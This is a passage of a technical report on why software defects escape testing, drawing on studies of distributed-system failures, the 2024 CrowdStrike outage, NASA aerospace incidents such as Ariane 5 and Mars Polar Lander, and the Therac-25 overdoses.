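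In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Standards bodies have partly accepted this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems but includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

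### Prior evidence

Engineers usually have some evidence about a program's reliability before they test it. They may know that the same team's earlier programs worked well, or that reviewers found few mistakes in the code. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with test results, but when the required failure rate is extremely low, nearly all the confidence that the program meets it has to come from the prior evidence.

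Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a program fails only once in a billion hours, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it fails once in 100,000 hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of the higher failure rate is still 9.9%. After 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years on one machine, it is about 4%. An engineer who needs to be nearly certain of the lower rate must therefore have been nearly certain of it before the tests began, and a good record on earlier projects seldom justifies that confidence.

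*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, by Bishop and Bloomfield, sets an upper limit on a program's expected failure rate using only an estimate of how many defects it had at release. A defect that causes λ failures per hour of use has a probability of e^(−λt) of staying hidden for t hours, so on average it contributes λe^(−λt) to the failure rate after that time. A defect with a large λ has probably caused a failure and been repaired by then, while one with a small λ may well remain but adds little to the failure rate. The contribution is greatest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e about 2.718. For N defects, the expected failure rate is at most N/(et). A program released with 100 defects should, after 1,000 machine-years of use, fail no more than about once in 27 machine-years.

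This is a useful guarantee for ordinary commercial software, and most of the industrial and experimental data that Bishop and Bloomfield examined roughly fit it. It is not a practical way to show that software meets the aviation requirement, since even one remaining defect would require about 420,000 years of use. The bound also assumes that engineers repair each defect as soon as it causes a failure, and that people keep using the program the same way. The reliability of one telephone switching system dropped after long use, apparently because newly installed switches had different settings or traffic.

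### Proof of correctness

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, including those no tester would try. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that life-critical systems need such proofs, but that the proofs are manageable only if engineers design the system with them in mind.

People make mistakes in proofs too. At IBM, Mills and colleagues had teams check by argument that every part of a program was correct before anyone ran it. Testers still found 53 errors in the first 20,000 lines of one product, which was a good result by the standards of the time. Cobb and Mills believed in 1990 that computers could check proofs only for small programs. Researchers have since produced proofs for compilers and for the core of an operating system that are checked by computer, and this checking removes most of the human mistakes.

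A checked proof, like a test, cannot catch a mistake in the specification. Proofs also rest on assumptions about the hardware that may be false. Butler and Finelli add that no experiment could show that one method of writing software produces extremely reliable systems more often than another. So a choice between methods, such as proof over voting, has to rest on reasoning or on extrapolation from less reliable programs.

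### What triggers defects in the field

Even extensive testing can miss the conditions that customers create. In *Software Defects and their Impact on System Availability* (1991), Mark Sullivan and Ram Chillarege studied defects that customers reported in an IBM operating system between 1986 and 1989. They recorded the programmer's mistake and the trigger, the event that made a dormant defect cause a failure. Triggers included values at the edge of what the program allowed, unusual timing, recent repairs, and recovery from an earlier error.

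Recovery code shows why laboratory testing and field use expose different defects. It runs only after something else has gone wrong, so testers have to deliberately cause the right kind of failure to exercise it. Customers' systems break in many ways on their own. Some failures happen only when several events occur in a particular order.

Sullivan and Chillarege looked especially at defects that made a program overwrite the wrong part of its memory, which did more damage on average than other defects. More of these defects came from edge-of-range values and from mistakes in reserving and releasing memory than from unlucky timing, which testers find hard to reproduce. This is mildly encouraging, because testers can deliberately try edge values if they know the limits.

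Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, followed a large operating system for two years after release and found that the mix of triggers changed. A record of only the first few months can therefore give a misleading idea of what testing missed.

### Failures that customers never report

IBM's records have no entry for a customer who restarted the machine and carried on. They also leave out failures that nobody noticed, such as a slightly wrong total in a long printout. Customers may also have no reason to call about a familiar failure because they already know how to avoid it.

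Missing reports make defects look rarer than they are. If customers reported only one in ten of the failures caused by a 5,000-year defect, IBM would receive one report a year from 50,000 installations instead of ten, and would estimate the interval at 50,000 years. If customers reported every kind of failure equally often, all the intervals in Adams's table would be too long by the same factor, but the shares of defects would keep the same pattern. But people probably complain more about a failure that stops their work every month than about one that vanishes after a restart, which would exaggerate the gap between common and rare defects.

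The same problem affects claims of perfect software. Cobb and Mills cite IBM's Wheelwriter, an electronic typewriter with 63,000 lines of code, which had been in use for more than six years with millions of users and no reported software failure. The software was probably very good, but someone whose typewriter misbehaves once is likely to switch it off and on again, and few typists would have suspected a programming mistake.

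## 198 user-reported failures in distributed data systems

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) traces 198 failures in open-source distributed systems from the first thing that went wrong to what the users saw. Distributed systems spread data and work across many machines, or nodes, so that the service continues when some of them break, but they still sometimes go down completely. Open-source projects, unlike most companies, publish their trouble tickets. The researchers read these tickets along with the discussions, logs and code, and reproduced 73 of the failures.

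### How the researchers chose the failures

The tickets came from five widely used systems.

| System | What it does | Reported failures | Sampled | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | Database | 3,923 | 40 | 2 |
| HBase | Database | 5,804 | 41 | 21 |
| HDFS | File system | 2,828 | 41 | 9 |
| MapReduce | Data analysis | 3,469 | 38 | 8 |
| Redis | In-memory data store | 1,192 | 38 | 8 |
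| Total | | 17,216 | 198 | 48 |

Yuan and colleagues kept only tickets from 2010 or later with a priority of "Major" or higher. They dropped tickets whose reporter was also assigned to fix them, because developers had probably found those failures in testing. They then randomly selected about 40 of the remaining tickets for each system. Every ticket in the sample describes a failure that the developers confirmed and resolved.

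A failure counted as catastrophic if it kept all or most users from using the system normally, for example by stopping the whole cluster or destroying most of the data. Of the 48 catastrophic failures, 21 were in HBase, so the findings about them depend heavily on one database. These findings are also less precise, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with the margin of about 7 that Yuan and colleagues give for the full sample.

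### Ordinary events in an unlucky order

HDFS cuts files into blocks and keeps copies of each block on several nodes. A central machine, the NameNode, keeps track of the copies. Each block has a version number that goes up when its contents change. One of the 198 failures happened in three steps:

1. A user uploads a file while only one storage node is running. The NameNode gives the block version number 100 and tells the node to store it. Because one copy is too few, the NameNode also adds "block A, version 100" to a list of blocks that need copying.
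2. The user appends data to the file. The storage node raises its version number to 101, but the entry on the NameNode's list still says 100.
3. Someone starts a second storage node. The NameNode tells the first node to send version 100 to the second. The first node has only version 101, so it refuses, and it goes on refusing each time the NameNode asks.

The block stays on one machine, and the user may lose the data if that machine breaks. Uploading, appending and adding a node are routine operations that cause no trouble individually. If the second node had started before the user appended anything, the version numbers would have matched and the copy would have succeeded.

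Of the 198 failures, 77% required more than one event, but 90% required no more than three. The order of events mattered in 88% of the failures that required more than one. Starting a service played a part in 58% of all the failures, a client writing data in 32%, a node becoming unreachable in 24% and a configuration change in 23%.

Most of the failures were easy to reproduce once the sequence of events was known. Three or fewer nodes were enough to reproduce 98% of them, even though they had typically occurred on large clusters. With the right sequence, 74% happened every time. A unit test, a short program that exercises one part of the code, could reproduce 77%, in some cases by simulating several nodes on one computer. None of the failures depended on the contents of users' data.

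Finding the sequence in advance is much harder. If testers can choose from 1,000 specific events, such as appending to a particular block or restarting a particular node, there are almost a billion ordered sequences of three. So the 77% is a good measure of how easily developers can reproduce a failure and check a repair, but not of how likely testers were to find the defect.

### Errors that the software had already signalled

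When an operation in a Java program fails, the program can "throw an exception", which interrupts the normal sequence and runs a handler, code written for such cases. In 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures (92%), the software signalled an error that need not have been serious, but the error-handling code then did the wrong thing. Only 25% of the other 150 failures involved incorrect error handling.

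The difference arises partly because these systems are designed to recover when disks and connections break, so one broken part can bring down the whole cluster only if the recovery also goes wrong. When the recovery works, nobody files a ticket, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their study missed the many errors that handlers dealt with correctly. The 92% therefore doesn't show that handlers usually fail. In the IBM operating system that Sullivan and Chillarege studied, faulty recovery also caused a larger share of high-impact failures (36%) than of all failures (21%), but the gap was much smaller.

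In 17 of the 48 cases the mistake was trivial. Twelve handlers ignored the error or only wrote it to a log. Four shut down the cluster because they caught a broader class of errors than the programmer intended. In HDFS, for instance, a storage node was meant to shut down if it had the wrong software version, but its handler caught every kind of error, so a brief glitch in the NameNode shut down all the storage nodes. The remaining handler, in MapReduce, contained a log message and the comment "TODO". It took down a cluster of 4,000 machines, and the user had to log in to each one to kill the processes left running.

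Another 11 handlers contained mistakes that only someone who knew the system would recognise, but any test that ran the handler would have exposed them. In HBase, a master node was recording that a server had opened part of a table when that server died. The master gave the same part to another server, which opened it before the first record was complete. The recording step then threw an exception because the part was already open, and the handler aborted, which took down the whole cluster. This sequence is very rare, but the handler would have aborted whenever the exception occurred.

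The remaining 16 were harder. In one, a client with faulty memory reported that almost every block it read was corrupt. The NameNode acted on these reports and marked good blocks as permanently lost for all clients. Nobody had anticipated such a client, so this failure is closer to a missing requirement than to a coding mistake.

Java encourages bad handlers because programs with certain kinds of exception won't compile without a handler, and the compiler accepts an empty one. Programmers may also neglect a handler because they think the error is impossible. One HBase handler contained only the comment "Will never happen", but the error could happen if a number grew too large, and ignoring it could have lost data. Yuan and colleagues found five empty handlers in their own code.

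### What Aspirator found

The researchers turned the trivial mistakes into three rules and wrote a program, Aspirator, to check code against them. It examines each handler in a Java program without running the program. It warns if the handler is empty or only writes to a log, contains "TODO" or "FIXME", or catches a broad class of errors and then shuts the system down.

Yuan and colleagues report that developers would have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems if they had used Aspirator and repaired what it found. The researchers had derived Aspirator's rules from these same failures, so a good result was to be expected. As a better test, they ran it on the latest versions of nine systems. It checked 36,745 handlers, in under 15 seconds per system, and produced 615 warnings. The researchers classed 121 of these as defects that could cause a failure, 379 as bad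 practice with unclear consequences, and 115 as false alarms. They reported 171 cases to the developers, who confirmed or repaired 143 and rejected 17.

Some of the developers wanted to fix every such handler, but one saw no reason to handle every exception. On the page that hosts their data, Yuan and colleagues write that the paper prompted HBase's developers to start addressing the problems.

### Whether simple testing would have prevented 58%

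Of the 48 defects, 17 were trivial mistakes, and any test of the handler would have exposed another 11. Yuan and colleagues say that simple testing could easily have detected these 28 defects, which make up 58% of the total. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

Hindsight bias is a smaller problem here than for most such claims. Testers could have started from the handler and forced the exception, without guessing the rare sequence of events that led to the HBase abort. They could also have listed every handler beforehand. For the trivial mistakes, a developer would have had about 70 warnings per system to read, which would take a few days.

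For the other 11 cases, each test is simple, but testing every error handler is harder. The versions of Cassandra, HBase, HDFS and MapReduce that Aspirator checked had about 13,000 handlers in total, and testing them all requires a way to trigger each error. The researchers concede that high coverage might be difficult to achieve.

Tests still miss much error-handling code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined changes that AI coding agents submitted to open-source projects. In Python, tests missed 81% of the new lines in error-handling blocks, compared with 63% of new lines that simply assign a value. In Java, they missed 86% of the error-handling lines and 16% of the assignments, though the first figure is based on only 43 lines. The study did not measure human programmers' changes in the same way, so these results don't show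 that agents are worse than people.

A bad handler is also only weak evidence that a catastrophic failure will follow. Aspirator found 500 of them in systems in daily use, and some may be like the defects in IBM's records that cause a failure once in thousands of years. De Pádua and Shang (2018), in *Studying the Relationship between Exception Handling Practices and Post-release Defects*, compared files that had defects after release with files that had none. In Hadoop, the project that includes HDFS and MapReduce, only two of 17 bad practices had a statistically significant link with defects. Files where more of the handlers logged the error had more defects, which fits Yuan and colleagues' findings. But the number of changes to a file and the number of people who had worked on it predicted defects far better. The study counted all defects, so it could have missed a practice that causes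 few problems but occasionally a catastrophic one.

A more serious weakness is that the sample contains only failures that somebody reported and developers resolved. Failures that happen every time are easier to resolve than ones that depend on timing. If developers resolve the repeatable ones twice as often, their 74% share of the sample would correspond to about 59% of all reported failures. The share that a unit test can reproduce is probably too high for the same reason.

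An earlier study, *Distributed-System Failures* (Rutherford, Carzaniga and Wolf, 2005), gives some idea of how many reports such filters discard. It examined closed reports from seven other open-source systems and found that 11% had too little information to use. In nearly 3%, the developers could not reproduce the problem. The study did not include reports that stayed open, where the hardest failures are likely to be. Newer collections also leave out open reports. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a set of defects for testing whether AI agents can diagnose them, includes only closed reports with a repair, and its selection criteria favour repairs confined to a small part of the code.

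*What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), by Liu, Lu and colleagues, covers all 112 severe incidents that software defects caused in Microsoft's Azure cloud service over six months in 2018. Such defects accounted for about 40% of severe incidents. The technology blogger Mytton reports that the most common type was code that failed to detect a broken component or responded to it wrongly. Error handling was therefore also a leading problem in a company's internal records, which don't depend on anyone choosing to file a public ticket.

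Many failures would remain even if every error handler were perfect, since Yuan and colleagues' simple tests would miss 20 of the 48 catastrophic failures and most of the other 150.

### Comparing defects that escaped with defects that testers caught

Yuan and colleagues had no data on the defects that testing had caught. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) collected both defects that testing caught and defects that escaped it, from open-source projects in Java and C/C++. They searched for code changes with words such as "fix" or "bug" in the description, extracted the function before and after the repair, and looked up the linked report.

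They then identified which defects had reached users. They counted a report as coming from a user if it had headings such as "steps to reproduce" or "expected behavior", and as coming from testing if it mentioned a failed test. If the text was unclear, they checked whether the reporter belonged to the project. They discarded reports with conflicting signs. They checked 400 classifications by hand and found 12 wrong.

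This produced 7,128 residual defects and 186,392 that testers had caught. The 26-to-1 ratio doesn't measure how well testing works, because the researchers discarded doubtful cases and many projects never open a report for a defect found in testing. For the comparison, they randomly sampled 7,128 caught defects from the same projects.

Escaped and caught defects differed most clearly in the age of the functions they were in. In a random pair of one escaped and one caught defect, the escaped one was in the older function about 81% of the time in the C and C++ projects and about 69% of the time in Java. Escaped defects in C and C++ were also in functions that programmers had changed more. The size and complexity of the functions hardly differed. Escaped defects took longer to resolve, with a median of 25 days against 14 in C and C++ and 28 against 14 in Java, though about the same number of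 people worked on them.

Cotroneo and colleagues suggest that old code accumulates unwritten assumptions, which a later change can break without failing any test. The HDFS failure would fit this explanation, since the code for copying blocks relied on a version number that the code for appending could change. But part of the age difference may come from the method. A defect has to reach users before they can report it, so the function will tend to be older by then. If projects adopted standard forms with headings like "steps to reproduce" only in later years, that would have the same effect. The method may also explain part of the difference in repair time, because a developer who finds a defect in testing may open the report with a repair almost ready. In C and C++, the most common time to close a report of a caught defect was zero days.

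The study gives fairly good evidence that defects that reach users are not simply the ones in the most complicated code, and weaker evidence that age itself hides them. It has no data on what triggered each failure, so it can't be used to test whether event order and error handling matter as much in these projects as in the five distributed systems.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of crashes and restarts on 19 July 2024. The outage disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how the defect reached users. The company was writing about its own mistake, but it published details of a crashed machine's memory that support its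 account of the crash.

CrowdStrike's program, called a sensor, runs inside the core of Windows, where a crash stops the whole computer. It compares activity on the machine with rules for recognising attacks, and CrowdStrike can send out new rules without changing the sensor's code. In February 2024 a new version of the sensor added a type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm as long as the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor then did not read the 21st value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule with a specific criterion in that field. The sensor tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

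| Stage | Why the defect got through |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | No check compared the 21 fields in the definition with the 20 values in the code |
| Tests during development | The 12 automated test cases had wildcards in the 21st field |
| Stress test | The test rule matched any value |
| First rules sent to customers | They also had wildcards in the 21st field, and worked |
| Automatic check of the July rules | The checking program relied on the definition, which promised 21 values |
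| Trial run of the July rules | CrowdStrike did not require one for each new rule |
| Running on customers' computers | The sensor did not check that a 21st value existed before reading it |
| Release | CrowdStrike did not send the rules to a small group of customers first |

Most of the catastrophic failures in Yuan and colleagues' sample involved a badly handled error signal. In this failure, the sensor gave no error signal because the check that would have produced one was missing. Order did matter, because the new type of rule looked safe only if the rules with wildcards came first.

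The failure was also easy to prevent, even allowing for hindsight. Testing each field in turn with a specific criterion would have taken 21 tests, and CrowdStrike now requires such tests for every type of rule. Even testers who didn't suspect the 21st field would have seen a crash if they had loaded the July rules on one Windows computer and waited for the kind of activity the rules covered.

The defect caused no crashes for five months, then crashed millions of computers within hours. Until then, customers had used only rules with a wildcard in the last field. If the defect had caused failures at a steady average rate, as Adams assumed of IBM's defects, months of trouble-free use on millions of machines would have been strong evidence that it was harmless. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing new rules in stages, so that a crash among the first customers can stop a release before it reaches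 the rest.

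## NASA's study of 55 aerospace software incidents

CrowdStrike can now stop a bad release once the first few customers' computers crash, but even the first launch of a rocket puts a real rocket at risk, and nobody can retrieve a spacecraft on its way to Mars. Space agencies therefore depend heavily on testing. When a defect still gets through, they often appoint a board to find out why, and many of the boards' reports are public. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Lorraine Prokop, NASA's Technical Fellow for Software, sorted 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 by how the software misbehaved, to help engineers prepare for the most likely kinds of failure.

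### How the teams chose and coded the incidents

Two NASA teams spent two years searching mission archives, aviation reports, books, journals and websites. They included an incident if software acted unexpectedly or failed to act, and the result was death, injury, a lost mission, lost time or money, or a serious close call. They also had to judge, in hindsight, that different software might have led to a better outcome, though the software did not have to be the root cause. Prokop remarks that in all 55 cases the software arguably did exactly what its programmers had told it to do.

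Spacecraft account for 31 of the incidents, launch vehicles and aircraft for eight each, and missiles for two. The other six are well-known cases from medicine and commerce, such as the Therac-25 and Facebook's 2021 outage. The teams asked six questions about each incident.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Did the software give wrong output, or go silent? | Wrong output 47 (85%), silent 8 (15%) |
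| Where did the error originate? | Code or logic 32 (58%), configurable data 9 (16%), unexpected sensor input 8 (15%), commands 6 (11%) |
| Would a reboot have cleared it? | Yes in 4 (7%) |
| Could extra code have prevented it? | Yes in 22 (40%) |
| Was it an "unknown-unknown", which the project could not reasonably have foreseen? | Yes in 9 (16%) |
| Was it a programming error in the traditional sense? | Yes in 10 (18%) |

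Traditional programming errors include typing mistakes and processes that interfere with each other's timing. The paper's abstract gives their share as 16%, but its list shows ten among the 55 incidents, which is 18%. None of the incidents came from a faulty compiler, operating system or programming language.

Software goes silent when it crashes or stops sending output. A simple timer can detect that and restart the computer. Wrong output is harder to detect, because a person or another program has to check it against a rough estimate of the right output.

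### Why restarting seldom helps

A restart clears the computer's working memory and runs the same program again. This helps if the error built up in memory, as it did in the Patriot's clock, but it doesn't correct faulty instructions or stored settings. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023), an earlier version of the study with 47 incidents, describes how the engine of the Soyuz TM-5 capsule shut down too soon when the crew tried to leave orbit in 1988. A second attempt failed the same way because the computer was running a program left over from docking with a space station months before. The crew came home a day late, after ground staff sent up new software. Restarting at a bad moment can also cause a failure. Israel's Beresheet lander crashed on the Moon in 2019 when repeated reboots shut down its engine during the descent.

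The dataset probably makes rebooting look less useful than it is, because it excludes problems that a restart clears quickly and without harm. The 85% figure for wrong output has a similar bias, because engineers have long fitted spacecraft with watchdog timers and spare computers, which deal with many silent failures before they become incidents. The figure is better evidence of what existing protections miss than of how software usually fails, but it is still a good reason to follow Prokop's advice and plan for wrong output at critical moments.

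### Requirements that nobody wrote

In 2007 a group of F-22 fighters lost navigation and communications when they crossed the 180th meridian on their first overseas deployment. The pilots followed their tankers back to Hawaii. Prokop asks whether somebody should have written a requirement for the software to handle crossing the International Date Line, or whether a realistic test flight would have been a better way to find the problem.

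Testers who work from a requirements document write at least one test for each requirement. If no requirement mentions the date line, they don't test crossing it, and the software can pass every test even if it can't handle the crossing. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't reveal the gap either, because this counts only code that exists.

Prokop therefore recommends setting aside part of the testing for situations outside the requirements, such as equipment faults, unlikely conditions and random inputs. She also wants engineers to "test like you fly", with real hardware, especially sensors, and to check settings and commands before each use. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) adds in-flight measures, including independent monitoring and a simple backup program with its own requirements and tests. A backup written from the same requirements,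 even in another language, would probably be missing the same code as the original.

Testing software in a simulator will not reveal a mistaken assumption that both share. In 1965 the Gemini 3 capsule landed 84 km short because it produced less lift than wind-tunnel tests had predicted. A simulation that used the wind-tunnel figures would have shown no error in the software.

### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two identical units that measured the rocket's movements, one active and one in reserve. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part aligned the sensors before launch and was useless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because on Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart of an interrupted countdown.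 It calculated a value that depended on horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value went over the limit.

The reserve unit shut down, and the active one did the same within a tenth of a second. Their specification required a shutdown after any software error because the designers had planned for random hardware faults that the other unit would not share. Restarting was not feasible because a unit cannot easily recalculate its orientation in flight. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart.

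Engineers had looked for this kind of error during development. They found seven variables at risk, protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was wrong for one of them, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the reasoning.

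Two kinds of test could have exposed the defect. The supplier could have mounted a unit on a turntable and fed it simulated signals for an Ariane 5 launch. Nobody ran that test, mainly because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Engineers also simulated complete flights many times, but with a software model in place of the real units. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992 because they considered the units fully tested already, doubted that the simulated signals would be precise enough, and needed a model to simulate equipment failures.

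The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the decision risky, because a full simulation should also test whether the parts work together in this particular rocket. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. Simulating the planned flight with the real equipment is an obvious test, and the engineers had originally intended to run it, so hindsight bias is not much of a concern here.

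### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was not designed to send data during its descent. It stopped transmitting just before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and controllers never heard from it again. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) therefore gives only a probable cause, that the software switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground, though the board had little doubt about it.

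Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. When the legs unfolded, at about 1,500 metres, the sensors tended to give a brief false signal. The software read them 100 times a second, and after two positive readings in a row it set a variable recording that the leg had landed. Nothing reset the variable when the signal stopped. At 40 metres the software began to act on the variable and cut the engines, so the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. The software also checked for faulty sensors at that height, but it looked only at the latest readings, which were normal again. Engineers on the next lander corrected the logic with one line of code that resets the variable before each check.

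The engineers knew about the false signals, and the software was supposed to ignore them. But the JPL Special Review Board found that the requirement did not specifically describe them, so the programmers did not properly allow for them. According to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), the test plans also did not call for a check that brief signals were harmless. Engineers tested the unfolding of the legs but did not repeat the full test after correcting the wiring. The project was also short of money, with a target cost about half that of the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission.

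Specialists identified the danger before the landing. After NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, that September, more than 50 experts reviewed the ways the landing might fail, including a false touchdown signal. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, described how it had designed and tested the software. The experts relied on this description instead of a test, and it left them with no concerns.

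While looking for the cause of the loss, investigators found another defect. If the lander's main receiver failed during the descent, the software would not switch to the backup until a command arrived, and the broken receiver could not deliver one. The tests that continued past landing had missed this because they always sent the lander commands after it touched down. The defect probably did not contribute to the loss, and it might never have been found without the investigation.

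### Defects that engineers caught before launch

Testing finds many mistakes in requirements, although both accidents suggest that it is bad at finding them. Robyn Lutz's *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993) covers 387 software errors that engineers caught late in testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came mostly from differences between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software had to work with other equipment. Lutz found few coding mistakes within a single module, probably because programmers had caught those earlier.

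Defects that reach users may therefore be much the same kind as those engineers catch late in testing. Catching them seems to depend on running the software with the rest of the system in realistic conditions, which is how engineers found the errors Lutz studied. The missing tests on Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander fit this explanation, which also supports Prokop's advice to test as you fly.

The comparison is loose, though. "Missing code" covers unexpected aerodynamics as well as gaps in a document, and it does not match Lutz's categories. The two studies also share only one spacecraft, Voyager 2, which Prokop includes because of a faulty command in 2023. A better test would apply one set of categories to the caught and escaped defects of the same missions.

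### How reliable the percentages are

The 55 incidents aren't a random sample, because the teams included whatever they could find with credible references. Even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 74% to 92% for the 85% figure, and about 28% to 53% for the 40% with missing code. The teams found five incidents from the 1960s, none from the 1970s and four from 2023 alone. NASA's bulletin describes significant failures as having occurred "steadily" since computers first flew in space, but the sample has a gap from 1969 to 1981, which more likely reflects which records survived or were easy to find than an absence of failures.

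The dataset also leaves out flights without an incident, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The percentages alone don't show how to divide testing time, although Prokop suggests matching tests to the ways errors usually appear. The best division also depends on how many defects each kind of testing finds per hour.

Several of the answers are matters of judgement, as Prokop acknowledges. In slides for a March 2024 workshop, Prokop (2024) changed two answers about rebooting, for a 2003 power blackout and the Facebook outage, from yes to no. This cut the share of silent failures that a reboot would have fixed from three in eight to one in eight. The answers on missing code are also debatable. Mars Polar Lander counts as missing code and Ariane 5 does not, yet a few lines to protect one conversion would have kept Ariane 5's units running.

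The dataset also assigns different origins to similar events. In 1982, a faulty command to the Viking 1 lander overwrote data that it needed to point its antenna. In 2006, a faulty command to Mars Global Surveyor overwrote data for its communications and for pointing its solar panels. The dataset attributes the Viking loss to a command but the Surveyor loss to code.

Some entries contain clear mistakes. The 2023 version says that the pilot died when an F-22 crashed in 1992, while the later paper mentions only the loss of the aircraft. The later paper lists SOHO, a solar observatory, under 1995 as a lost mission. According to the official investigation report (NASA/ESA, 1998), SOHO launched in 1995 and controllers lost contact with it on 25 June 1998. They regained contact that August, and SOHO resumed taking pictures of the Sun.

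The dataset also attributes the SOHO incident to missing code. The NASA/ESA investigators found nothing wrong on board and blamed errors on the ground. Someone had left a command out of a stored sequence, so the spacecraft could not restart a gyroscope it needed in an emergency. Another sequence left a second gyroscope on the wrong setting, which triggered the emergency. Controllers corrected that setting, but later switched the second gyroscope off because it disagreed with the first, which they didn't realise had stopped. NASA's ASK Magazine (2013) calls the new command sequences software modifications, so the label "code" is defensible, but "commands" seems more accurate.

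The dataset also lists the loss of a small rocket, Red Tigress I, under sensor input, although the incident's title begins "Bad command". Moving SOHO, Mars Global Surveyor and Red Tigress I to "commands" would raise that category from 11% to 16%, the same share as configurable data.

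## Medical device recalls and adverse event reports

When a machine injures a patient who is already ill, the hospital may not realise that the machine caused the injury. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), told three hospitals that this could not happen. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

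### How the Therac-25 overdosed patients

The machine treated patients with either X-rays or electrons. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did, because the beam first passed through a target and a filter that absorbed much of it. For electron treatment, magnets spread the beam over the skin. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into place, and the X-ray beam was extremely dangerous if the turntable was not in the X-ray position.

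The software had a race condition, a defect in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. It could cause an overdose as follows:

1. The operator types "x" for X-rays by mistake, fills in the rest of the prescription and reaches the bottom of the screen. One task reads the entry, chooses beam settings for X-rays and starts adjusting a set of magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
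2. The operator notices the mistake, moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" for electrons and returns to the bottom before the eight seconds are over.
3. A second task reads the new entry and moves the turntable to the electron position. The first task should also notice the change, but it looks for changes only during the first of several short waits. It keeps the X-ray settings.
4. The screen shows that the beam is ready, and the operator turns it on.

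In March 1986, a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, gave a man perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second instead of the prescribed 180. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose lower than prescribed, so the operator pressed a key to continue, and the machine fired again. The man died five months later. Operators had learned to ignore such messages, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

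Only an operator who typed quickly could trigger the defect, and AECL's tests had not found it. The company's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. By the 3/n rule, 2,700 hours without a failure would show only that the software failed less than about once in 900 hours. AECL's 1983 safety analysis, which apparently left out software errors, had nevertheless put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion.

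An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same defect, but its separate protective circuits stopped the beam and nobody was injured. AECL replaced many such safeguards with software checks in the Therac-25. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he worked out that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions were triggering the defect.

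The last overdose, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, came from a different defect, similar to the one in the vaccine refrigerator. The program checked the turntable's position only if a certain variable was not zero, and it added one to that variable hundreds of times while the operator set up a treatment. The variable could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give the command when the variable was zero. The patient was due to receive 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. MacKenzie counted two deaths from the Therac-25, but Leveson and Turner report that this man, who already had terminal cancer, also died of complications related to the overdose.

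Leveson and Turner say that coding mistakes like these rarely cause accidents, and they attribute most computer-related accidents to mistakes in requirements. This agrees with Lutz's findings on spacecraft software. Leveson and Turner also blame the Therac-25 accidents less on the particular coding mistakes than on a design that relied on software alone for safety.

### Warnings that did not reach other hospitals

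AECL had sold only eleven of the machines, and by the end of 1985 three of them had each overdosed a patient. Anyone who knew of all three cases could hardly have attributed them to chance.

| Overdose | Hospital | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Told the hospital's physicist that the beam could not fire without spreading |
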